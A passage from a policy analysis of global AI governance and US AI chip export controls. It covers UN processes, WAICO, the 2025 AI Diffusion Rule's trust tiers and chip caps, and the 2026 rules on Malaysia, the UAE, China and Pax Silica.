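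Small groups can also grow. In 1987 about two dozen states signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first, and both could have produced the chemicals in large quantities. The members restricted trade with outsiders and in 1990 agreed on a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991, India joined in 1992, and every UN member eventually joined. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds a partly similar pattern in AI, where restricted groups develop the core initiatives but remain open to interested outsiders.

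Latecomers usually have to accept a text that others wrote. China and India could bargain for the fund because the protocol would have failed without them. Togo wouldn't have had that advantage then and wouldn't have it with AI.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also describes many UN members as indifferent and says that Russia and Iran reject multilateral cooperation on AI. Both points are now outdated, because AI dominated the 2026 General Assembly and Russia and Iran have signed WAICO's founding agreement.

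### Deciding well and in time

A body that includes every state moves slowly. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, finds it ironic that UN bodies are trying to govern technologies that "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form". The Global Dialogue first met 21 months after UN members promised it, while the United States and China allowed themselves about two months for their own dialogue.

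The UN also tends to produce weak texts. When a body decides by consensus, any member can block a sentence, so the final text contains only what the most reluctant government will tolerate. CSIS describes the resolution that created the Dialogue as a "minimum common denominator" outcome.

Voting avoids the veto, but it allows a draft to pass without the support of most members. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee in which every member has a seat approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The 79 were about two-fifths of the UN's membership. The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, and Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it tried to influence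 another UN process before governments had properly discussed the matter.

The vote is poor evidence that the 57 reject an inclusive body. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and the Assembly had created the panel and the Dialogue without a vote a year earlier. But the vote does show that a majority can adopt a text over the objections of the states where much of the AI industry is based. Consensus would have kept those states' support but produced a weaker text.

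Zambia abstained for another reason, saying that developing countries had no secured funding to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. Zambia's vote counts as much as Germany's, but a government that can't pay for specialists will have little influence on the text before the vote. Training could narrow the gap, though the country that pays for it has some influence over what the trainees learn. China offered 5,000 AI training places to people from developing countries when it launched WAICO, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from CISS at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

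Universal bodies can act faster if members delegate. The director-general of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency after consulting an expert committee, without a vote by member states. An AI body could similarly let a technical panel issue warnings while governments negotiated principles more slowly. But states are most willing to delegate to bodies that can't give them orders.

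The United States' absence is harder to work around. CSIS judged that the American rejection substantially reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance, because global governance means little without the country that leads in the technology. Aneja and Gupta value the Dialogue as a space for long-ignored countries, but agree it can't bypass a state whose policies influence so many others.

The law of the sea offers some encouragement, because the United States accepts most of the 1982 UN convention as customary law even though it never joined. It doesn't accept the parts on deep-sea mining, and in 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters outside the UN system. Powerful states that stay out of a treaty often follow the rules that suit them, but limits on training frontier models are among the rules least likely to suit the country that trains the most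 capable ones.

### Whether authorship makes states obey

The practical argument that states keep rules they helped write has some experimental support. In a 2010 study, the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had students play a game in which each could gain by cheating a partner. The students voted on whether to fine cheats, and a computer then randomly either followed the vote or ignored it and imposed an outcome. Students cooperated more under a fine they had chosen than under an identical fine the computer had imposed. The random step helps separate the effect of choosing a rule from the tendency of cooperative people to choose such rules.

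Evidence from students may not apply to governments, however, because a new government may feel no loyalty to a treaty that its predecessor negotiated. The record of real treaties is also hard to interpret. States keep most of their agreements, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that this is largely because most agreements require little that states would not have done anyway. When an agreement requires a real sacrifice, they argued, members need a way to punish those who break it. On that view, WAICO could report perfect compliance even if its rules had not changed what any member did.

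Helping to write a rule probably improves compliance most when the rule is a small burden and needs many states to take part, such as reporting accidents in a common format. A ban on a profitable kind of model would need inspection and penalties, whoever wrote it. Rules on training frontier models depend almost entirely on compliance by the United States and China. If taking part makes states more likely to comply, those two need seats most, and a text adopted over American objections would give the United States no sense of authorship.

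### The American reasons for refusing

The Trump administration set out its reasons in July 2025, in a policy paper reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan supports cooperation among "like-minded nations" but makes three complaints about the work of international bodies, including the UN, the G7 and the OECD:

- Too many of their efforts have promoted burdensome regulations.
- Some have produced vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas that conflict with American values.
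- Chinese companies have influenced some of them in order to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

Elsewhere the plan calls for "plurilateral" controls, which several chosen states agree on, so that Washington doesn't have to rely only on treaty bodies.

The administration could also spread American standards through exports, without negotiating a treaty. The summary of the *AI Action Plan* on the White House's AI website predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". An executive order issued the same day, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), aims for worldwide adoption of American AI technologies, standards and governance models. It directs the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer complete packages for particular countries, from chips and data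 centres to models, security measures and applications. Federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and insurance. A ministry that buys one trains its staff on it and writes its own rules around it, and after a few years switching to a different standard would be expensive.

Trump later put the point more bluntly at the General Assembly in September 2026, when he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). In June, Jacob Helberg, an Under Secretary of State, had told a Pax Silica summit that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

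The complaint about burdensome rules is weak against the current UN process, because neither the panel nor the Dialogue can impose rules. It is stronger against a future body with binding powers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that a durable global regime is possible, since policing limits on AI might require surveillance of all its uses worldwide. It recommends that the United States concentrate on domestic rules that other countries could copy. Supporters of a global regime could answer that if the limits applied only to training, inspectors would need to watch only a few very large data centres.

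The complaint about values applies equally to the American alternative. If Americans shouldn't have to live under codes that reflect other people's values, Indonesians can say the same about governance models that come with an American data centre. They have a real freedom to refuse to buy, but they have no vote on what those models contain.

To counter Chinese influence, the plan recommends using America's position in international bodies to argue for its own approach. CSIS concluded that the administration had instead decided to minimise the role of such bodies, leaving a vacuum that China appeared ready to fill. Ten months later, China had WAICO. But taking part wouldn't have guaranteed success for the United States, which lost heavily when it voted on the scientific panel.

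Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head two leading American developers, disagree with Trump. They told the Security Council in September 2026 that companies' self-regulation was not enough, and asked for global standards (Swartz (2026), in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*). Both know the systems better than most diplomats do, but their companies could also afford to comply with expensive rules more easily than smaller rivals could. Trump's own administration does not deny that some risks cross borders, since Bessent described the talks with China as a guard against shared risks.

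Adoption is probably the strongest part of the American case, because it can spread a standard before diplomats have agreed on an agenda. Its weakness is supply, since a government can't adopt an American standard along with American chips if it can't get a licence for the chips. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, argues that governance is the layer of AI technology where the United States is weakest, and that broad US export controls limit the country's ability to sell complete packages.

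## What a trust tier is: the US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

A trust tier is a class of countries or companies that receive the same terms of access to chips because officials judge that they pose a similar risk. Officials make and publish this judgement once for the whole tier instead of assessing each buyer separately, so buyers can look up what they are allowed to buy.

The fullest written example of trust tiers is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week in office. The rule shows how a government might define trust, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it, so there is no record of how its limits would have worked.

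An exporting government can place its trust in different things:

- **A country.** Officials expect its government to stop smugglers and not to misuse the chips itself.
- **A company.** Officials expect it to guard its data centres, know its customers and resist pressure from a hostile state.
- **A use.** Officials consider an activity harmless almost regardless of who does it, such as testing finished chips in a factory.

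These judgements can conflict. A careful company may operate in a country with weak customs checks, and a company in a closely allied country may rent its chips to someone who plans to train a dangerous model. Most of the rule's complexity comes from combining all three judgements.

### Three groups of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the full text of the rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement by different amounts for different groups.

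The 19 members of the top group were the United States and Canada, five in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand) and 12 in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). Companies based there needed no licence to buy any number of chips for use there. The buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer was receiving the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s or more.

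Macau and the 24 countries under a US arms embargo were at the other end, and BIS kept its existing strict rules for them. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), lists them. They include China, Russia and Iran, but also Cyprus, an EU member.

The remaining countries, about 150, fell into a middle group that included Poland, Israel, India, Brazil and Kenya. Their companies could buy chips, but only in limited numbers or after meeting extra conditions.

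BIS gave two criteria for the top group. A country's government must have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies, and the country must have "an ecosystem that will enable and encourage firms" to use advanced AI in ways that advance the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. Six pages later, BIS instead described the second criterion as an ecosystem for activities that may have significant economic benefits.

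The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed pointed out that a company's treatment depended on where its headquarters were as well as where it wanted the chips. A Polish company that opened a data centre in Berlin could not use the exception for Germany, because Poland was outside the top group. A Chinese company's subsidiary faced a presumption of denial in any country.

### The routes to chips in the middle group

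BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), so they did not depend on the model of chip. The commonly quoted chip counts come from dividing these limits by the H100's TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a limit that allowed 50,000 H100s would have allowed only about 22,000 B200s.

The easiest route was for small orders. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. It had to buy directly, not through a distributor. BIS counted a corporate family as one buyer, so a company couldn't increase its allowance by creating subsidiaries. The White House expected most orders to use this route, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

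For larger orders, a company could apply for an ordinary licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for that country reached a total of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. After that, it would deny applications. The cap applied to the chips in place, so a chip that broke or left the country made room for another. BIS required a purchase order with each application and generally gave the buyer one year to take delivery, to stop speculative claims on the cap.

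A government could double its country's cap to about 100,000 H100s by giving the US government assurances about how it would protect the chips. According to the White House, these arrangements would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. When BIS published the rule, its list of countries that had given assurances was empty.

A company that wanted more could apply to become a national validated end user. BIS would approve it for one country at a time, and its limit there rose in steps:

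| Period | Limit per company in one country (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| April–June 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
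| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Each figure is cumulative. BIS chose the steps so that each company would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster needed to train the most advanced models. However, the limit applied to each company separately, and several companies could qualify in the same country. Three approved companies in India could together have held 960,000 H100s by 2027, while the national cap for everyone else in India stayed at 50,000.

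The last route was for companies based in the top group. A universal validated end user needed only one approval to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but had to observe limits on where it put its computing power:

- no more than 7% in any one country outside the top group;
- no more than 25% outside the top group altogether;
- for American companies, at least half in the United States.

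An American company with a million H100s could therefore put up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 across all middle-group countries, if it kept at least 500,000 at home. These percentage limits favoured large companies. A cloud company with 20,000 chips could place only 1,400 in Malaysia under them, fewer than the small-order exception allowed. It could instead apply for national status there, which BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries.

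Another exception depended mainly on what the chips were for. A private company in the middle group could receive chips without a licence or a cap to develop, manufacture or store them, but not to train a model. For example, a Malaysian plant that packaged chips for customers elsewhere could keep doing so without using up Malaysia's cap, as long as it recorded how many chips came in and went out.

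### What a trusted company had to do

The conditions for validated end users come closest to a test of trustworthiness, because an inspector could check most of them. BIS based the core conditions on the standard that the US government applies to cloud services for its most sensitive unclassified data, and required an accredited outside assessor to confirm compliance every year. The physical rules banned windows in server rooms and required each site to have either guards on patrol around the clock or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes.

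The company also had to report twice a year how many chips it had at each site, and to plan for their safe transport and disposal. Applicants for national status had to show that they could prove the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested, as one method, measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the data centre and secure servers nearby, since the signal would take too long if the chip had been moved to another continent.

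The company also could have no ties to the military and intelligence bodies that US export rules single out, and had to vet everyone with unescorted access to a data centre. It had to respect human rights and prevent its chips from being used for censorship or unlawful surveillance. It also had to end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. This last condition had a security purpose, because equipment can contain hidden means of access, but it would also have protected American suppliers from their main rivals.

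BIS still treated companies differently when their physical security was the same. For universal status, it promised not to add requirements beyond the published ones and aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days. For national status, it reserved the right to add requirements based on the location's risks, gave no deadline, and asked for a list of the data centre's customers.

National status also depended on politics. One part of the rule made it conditional on an arrangement between the company's government and the United States, and BIS could withdraw the status if either government ended the arrangement. Another part provided only that officials "may" seek such assurances. On the stricter reading, a company with perfect security would not have qualified if its government had refused to sign.

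### The control on model weights

Until 2025, BIS controlled chips but not the models trained on them. The rule added a licence requirement for exporting model weights, which make up most of a model's parameters. BIS reasoned that someone who steals a finished model doesn't need the chips that produced it. It added that a thief could copy the weights and send them anywhere, so one leak might be impossible to reverse.

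The control covered unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model described earlier, trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶, would just have qualified. BIS would by default refuse licences for buyers based outside the top group. Companies based in the top group could store weights in most of the world without a licence if the facility met the security standards. To slow theft, one standard required any connection fast enough to leak the whole model within six months to be limited to a narrow, reviewed interface.

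BIS exempted open-weight models because it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies currently outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal it. The control would therefore have loosened whenever someone published a better open model. If the rule had still been in force when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, closed models weaker than Kimi K3 would have been exempt, even though Moonshot is a Chinese company.

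The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A hospital in Nairobi could send questions to the best American model but could not have a copy of it. The rule was stricter about training. Even an American company with universal status could run a frontier model in a middle-group country but needed special permission to train one there. For training, BIS's trust therefore depended on the place and the use as well as the company.

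### A company that wants 120,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company headquartered in Malaysia wants to install 120,000 H100s in a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur. At 15,824 TPP each, the chips total about 1.9 billion TPP.

The company would need about 70 years to buy all its chips through small orders of 1,700 a year. The White House stated that these orders would not count against Malaysia's cap.

Ordinary licences would count towards the cap, because the rule added up the chips that BIS had licensed. Even if no other Malaysian buyer bought any, the company could get only 50,000 chips. An agreement between the two governments would raise that to 100,000, which is still too few. Three years of small orders would add 5,100.

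National validated end user status is the route that works. Its limit reached 120,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly the size of the order, so the company could install 100,000 by the end of 2025 and the rest from January. The company would first have to pass the security review, and Malaysia would probably have to reach an arrangement with Washington. The rule explicitly excludes these chips from the national cap, and BIS confirmed in its answers to common questions that an approved company gets its own allocation.

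The company could not apply for universal status because its headquarters were outside the top group. But it could rent chips from an American company with that status, and BIS confirmed that those chips would not count against the national cap either. To put 120,000 chips in Malaysia within the 7% limit, the American company would need about 1.7 million worldwide. If two American companies each supplied half, each would need only about 860,000.

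| Route | Most the company could get | Enough for the order? | Counts against the national cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 a year | No | No |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000, or 100,000 with a government agreement | No | Yes |
| National validated end user | 120,000 from January 2026 | Yes | No |
| Renting from universal validated end users | Depends on the owners' size | Possibly | No |

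The cap of 50,000, the number most often quoted from the rule, therefore limited only how many chips could go to companies that BIS had not approved, not Malaysia's total. The Malaysian company could reach its 120,000, but only by opening its sites and records to American inspectors or renting from an American competitor that had done so.

### Trustworthiness, alliance or commercial interest

The membership of the top group is hard to explain by trustworthiness alone. BIS published the criteria but no assessment of any country, so Poland could not find out which criterion it had failed. The rule explained how a country could double its cap, but not how it could join the top group.

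An older BIS exception for many sensitive goods, Strategic Trade Authorization, offers a rough comparison. It has two classes of trusted country, with Poland, Portugal and India in the more favoured class and Taiwan in the less favoured one. The AI rule reversed this order, favouring Taiwan over the other three. The older list is partly political too, because it relies heavily on membership of international export-control groups that Taiwan cannot join. But it suggests that BIS had been content with Poland's controls for goods other than AI chips.

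Formal alliances don't explain the list either. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were outside the top group, while neutral Ireland was in it. The list also divided the EU's single market, where goods normally move freely. Ten EU members were in the top group, 16 were in the middle group, and Cyprus was in the embargoed one. Steptoe, another law firm, reported that several American allies, including Poland and Israel, resented the ranking. Some EU officials feared losing access to chips they needed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

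Commercial interest and control of the supply chain explain some of the choices. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make machines, memory or chips that American companies can't do without, and Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales of chip-making machines to China. The White House said it wanted "the world's AI" to run "on American rails". The scheme also favoured American cloud companies over local ones, which had to apply country by country and disclose their customers.

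A government that cared only about sales would not have capped them in about 150 countries. Several prominent American technology companies criticised the rule for hurting their business, although some AI companies supported it, as Steptoe noted. The rule also restricted American companies more than their foreign rivals by requiring them to keep half of their computing power in the United States.

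No single criterion explains the list that BIS published. Officials probably weighed the risk of diversion, security ties and a country's place in the chip supply chain together, which the second criterion allowed by referring to common interests. BIS could fairly argue that it placed countries in the middle group by default and was not accusing them of anything, since their companies could earn better terms. That argument is stronger for companies, which had a published list of requirements to meet, than for governments, which could get a larger cap but had no way to gain equal status.

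### Withdrawal

The rule took effect in January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Steptoe, the administration's two main reasons were that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. BIS objected in particular that the rule relegated dozens of countries to a second tier.

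The reactions of Poland, Israel and the EU give the diplomatic complaint good support. The complaint about innovation is harder to judge because the rule had not yet required any company to comply. Critics argued that the limits were too complicated and would push undecided countries towards Chinese suppliers. The rule's defenders could answer that the alternative, negotiating with each country separately, would leave companies less certain about what they could build.

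Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who headed BIS, promised "a bold, inclusive strategy to American AI technology with trusted foreign countries". The administration had objected to the published ranking, but it still intended to sell according to trust. Steptoe expected the administration to announce large deals that week with G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, and thought the rule would have barred them. The rule might still have allowed some of the chips, because each company could have had up to 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 if BIS had approved it as a national validated end user.

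The rule stayed in the regulations for the next 18 months but was not enforced. The official record in BIS (2025) shows 67 public comments and an entry on the government's regulatory agenda for rescinding it. In January 2026, BIS (2026) opened case-by-case review for chips like the H200 by amending a paragraph from the 2025 rule. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the security conditions for validated end users were still in the code in late August. A change of policy could in principle have revived the limits without a new rule, so a company planning a data centre in the middle group could not be sure they were gone.

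BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 in a Federal Register notice (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). The notice restored the earlier licence requirements and, as Morrison Foerster explained, extended them to five more countries, all from the old middle group. A Polish company can now buy H100s for use in Poland without a licence or a cap, while a Malaysian company needs a licence and no longer has a published figure for how many chips it can expect.

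## How trust is judged since the tiers were dropped

When the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it stopped assigning every country to a published tier but kept assessing buyers. By late 2026, American officials were considering where a company's parent is based, how likely chips are to be diverted from a country, what a government offers in return, and whether it has joined a group of partners. These criteria can lead to opposite judgments of the same country. Singapore, for example, became an American partner in December 2025 and appeared on a list of diversion risks eleven months later.

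### Where the parent company is based

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Norway needs a licence to buy advanced chips, while a Norwegian company doesn't, under the requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026.

BIS had introduced the requirement in November 2023 as a separate control. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into its worldwide licence requirement, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied, and BIS replied that it did because it predated the Diffusion Rule. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* BIS also told genuine data-centre operators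 that they could keep using the chips they already had, "until further notice".

An exporter can usually check a company's headquarters easily from company records. But the test result depends more on the parent company's government than on the company itself. American officials worry that Beijing can order any Chinese company to help it, and a 2017 Chinese law does require organisations to support state intelligence work. So a Chinese-owned data centre would need a new owner to get a better grade, however good its security.

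The test also misses companies that have no Chinese parent but work for Chinese customers. A company's nationality can also be hard to determine. US officials suspect the firm Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, calls it a Singapore company, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, calls it Chinese.

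### Countries where chips might leak

The November 2026 rule judges trust by country. It requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion there. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A country that tolerates evasion could also get a lower status across the export control system.

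BIS exempted American companies there, provided that the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese company has to apply for one, even though Japan was in the old top tier.

The exemption has a security rationale, since American prosecutors can reach an American parent company much more easily than a Malaysian one. But BIS said it listed Malaysia because of the risk in the country, and a corrupt warehouse manager could steal chips from either company. If BIS thinks American ownership reduces that risk enough, it could test whether a Japanese or Malaysian owner with the same guards, records and inspections reduces it too. The Diffusion Rule at least had a procedure for that, called validated end user status.

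The November rule also affects companies that design chips. Plants that make or package advanced chips must presume that certain designs are for AI data centres unless there is evidence against it. BIS gave designers based in countries that need a licence fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Malaysian designer could now find it harder to get an advanced chip made in Taiwan, even if the chip has nothing to do with frontier AI.

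### Data centres with Chinese customers

A Chinese company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them. American export law allowed this for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

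The November rule narrows that gap with its licence requirement for data centres, anywhere in the world, that give such companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758, or about 760 chips

About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, each with a TPP of about 36,000, would reach the same limit. Two linked sites that each rented 400 H100s to Chinese customers would together provide about 12.7 million TPP and need a licence, although neither site would need one alone.

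The threshold is low enough to block frontier training. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than 12 years to train the hypothetical trillion-parameter model described earlier. At peak speed, the same chips could still give customers about 30 million answers a day from that model. A Chinese company can therefore run a sizeable service from a data centre abroad without the data centre needing a licence under this control.

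BIS reviews applications case by case. The requirement also covers chips already in place, so a data centre will need a licence if it later takes on large Chinese customers. Operators that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable, which is understandable given the advice of 2009 and 2014.

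BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop, because it does not see the same threat in them. The exception depends on how chips are used, which will be hard to check. A chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and the data-centre operator may not know which its customer is doing.

### Chips in exchange for commitments

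The Gulf states gained access mainly by negotiation. In May 2025, days after the administration announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, Trump visited Abu Dhabi and agreed on a very large AI campus there, which the Emirati company G42 would build with American partners. The United Arab Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

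The licence-free access that BIS granted the Emirates in July 2026 went further and reversed the country's position relative to Singapore. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send these chips to the Emirates but not to Singapore. By the end of November 2026, they needed one to supply a local company in Singapore but not an approved company in Abu Dhabi.

Defenders of the Emirati deal can say that the country earned it. G42 had begun removing Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and a government that negotiates directly with Washington can accept obligations that a private buyer can't. But only some of the Emirati promises have much to do with trust. Inspections and tighter customs checks make chips less likely to be diverted. An Emirati investment in a Texas data centre may help the American economy, but it doesn't make a data centre in Abu Dhabi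 safer.

Officials tried to turn this kind of bargaining into a rule. In early March 2026 the Commerce Department had a draft that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The Reuters journalists Alper and Nellis described how its conditions would have increased with the size of the installation:

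- To qualify for an exemption from the full process, the exporter would have had to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have had to use software that stops them from being linked into a cluster.
- Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government to the US government. The administration already required these from Saudi Arabia.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also have involved visits by American export control officials.

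The draft was therefore another scheme of published steps, but it graded orders by size, whereas the Diffusion Rule had mainly graded countries. Grading by size makes some sense, because a thousand chips in careless hands are less dangerous than a hundred thousand. The reported assurances also resemble those a government could give under the Diffusion Rule to raise its country's cap to about 100,000 H100s. An industry source called the draft "diffusion 2.0" in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026).

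Axios also reported that Trump saw chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries and would probably want some control over how much each received. A fixed table of conditions would have limited that control. The Commerce Department praised its Middle East agreements and said that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach. A few days later, on 13 March, a government website listed the draft as withdrawn without giving a reason, and an official described the discussions as preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

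Three days later the Commerce Department invited American companies to propose complete AI packages for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) interprets American policy as having two tracks, with tiered review restricting chips while the export programme spreads American technology and security standards. The first track had just lost its draft rule, but negotiations with individual governments continued.

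### Membership of Pax Silica

The United States has also formed a group of countries through the Pax Silica declaration. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom were among those that signed in December 2025. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February, and the group now has 24 signatories.

The signatories promise to cooperate on the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. They also promise to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern and to reduce their dependence on suppliers that could use that dependence to pressure them. The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, and includes no funding, so governments and investors have to agree on money for joint projects separately.

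The membership differs a good deal from the top group of the Diffusion Rule. It includes Singapore, Israel, India, Qatar and the Emirates, which the rule placed in its middle group. A country can apparently become a partner by having something the others need, such as capital, engineers or minerals, without first convincing BIS that its customs service can catch smugglers.

Pax Silica members mostly receive a place in the discussions and a better chance of taking part in joint projects, but no right to chips. BIS gave the Emirates their exemption by a separate decision, and membership did not keep Singapore off the November list. The State Department runs Pax Silica, while BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, so a government can be on good terms with one and still worry the other.

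Support for the rival organisation, WAICO, does not seem to explain the list either. Indonesia and Brazil had signed its founding agreement in July 2026, which could make the licence requirement look like a punishment, but BIS gave diversion as its reason. BIS also did not add Tanzania or Togo, which had signed too, though this is weak evidence because neither country buys many advanced chips.

### Easier terms for China, harder terms for partners

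These rules are hard to read as one consistent scale of trust. The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review for H200s bound for China, and ten months later BIS added requirements for five countries that the United States does not treat as adversaries. The table compares several buyers who each want 1,000 H200s for their own use.

| Buyer | Terms under the rules of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | No licence |
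| Approved company in the United Arab Emirates | No licence since July |
| American company in Malaysia | No licence, but the exporter files reports |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence required since November |
| Chinese company in China | Licence required; case-by-case review since January if the chips come from the United States and the exporter meets the conditions |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence required; presumption of denial under the January rule |

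The January policy covers chips only up to a TPP of 21,000, so a Chinese company that applied for a B200 would still face a presumption of denial. The table therefore doesn't show that Washington trusts China more than Malaysia.

The conditions for chip sales to China are also strict. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The laboratory that tests the chips can't have a financial interest in the deal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

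There is a good argument that the two policies depend on each other, because checks in Southeast Asia make licensed purchases the practical way for Chinese companies to get H200s. If a company could buy smuggled ones through Malaysia, it would have little reason to accept these conditions, and the limit on sales to China would have little effect.

This argument works for the Malaysian company but not for the Chinese subsidiary. BIS judges each application for H200s on its merits when a Chinese company wants them at home, but by default refuses the same chips to the company's subsidiary in Malaysia. If the danger is what the parent might do with the chips, the chips are surely no safer in China, where American inspectors have less access and the Chinese government has more. BIS justified the January rule by the benefits of American leadership in AI. Supporters often add that sales to China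 keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia instead of Huawei, but sales to a subsidiary abroad would do the same.

The quantities allowed are also hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to customers in the United States, up to 500,000 could go to China under the 50% limit. Those chips would have about 660 times the computing power that Chinese customers can rent in a foreign data centre before the operator needs a licence.

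Money explains part of the difference. In December 2025 Trump announced that the US government would take 25% of H200 sales to China. The following month he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips imported for customers outside the United States (Mayer Brown, *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States to qualify for the easier review, so the government can charge the tariff when they arrive. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the tariff covered only two narrow ranges of performance and memory speed, and that the White House gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. BIS named the same two chips in the January rule.

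Because a tariff can't make a buyer more trustworthy, the January policy is better understood as a trade in which Washington accepts some risk from older chips in return for revenue and influence over a market. A government may reasonably make that trade, but doing so makes it harder to tell Malaysia that security is the only concern.

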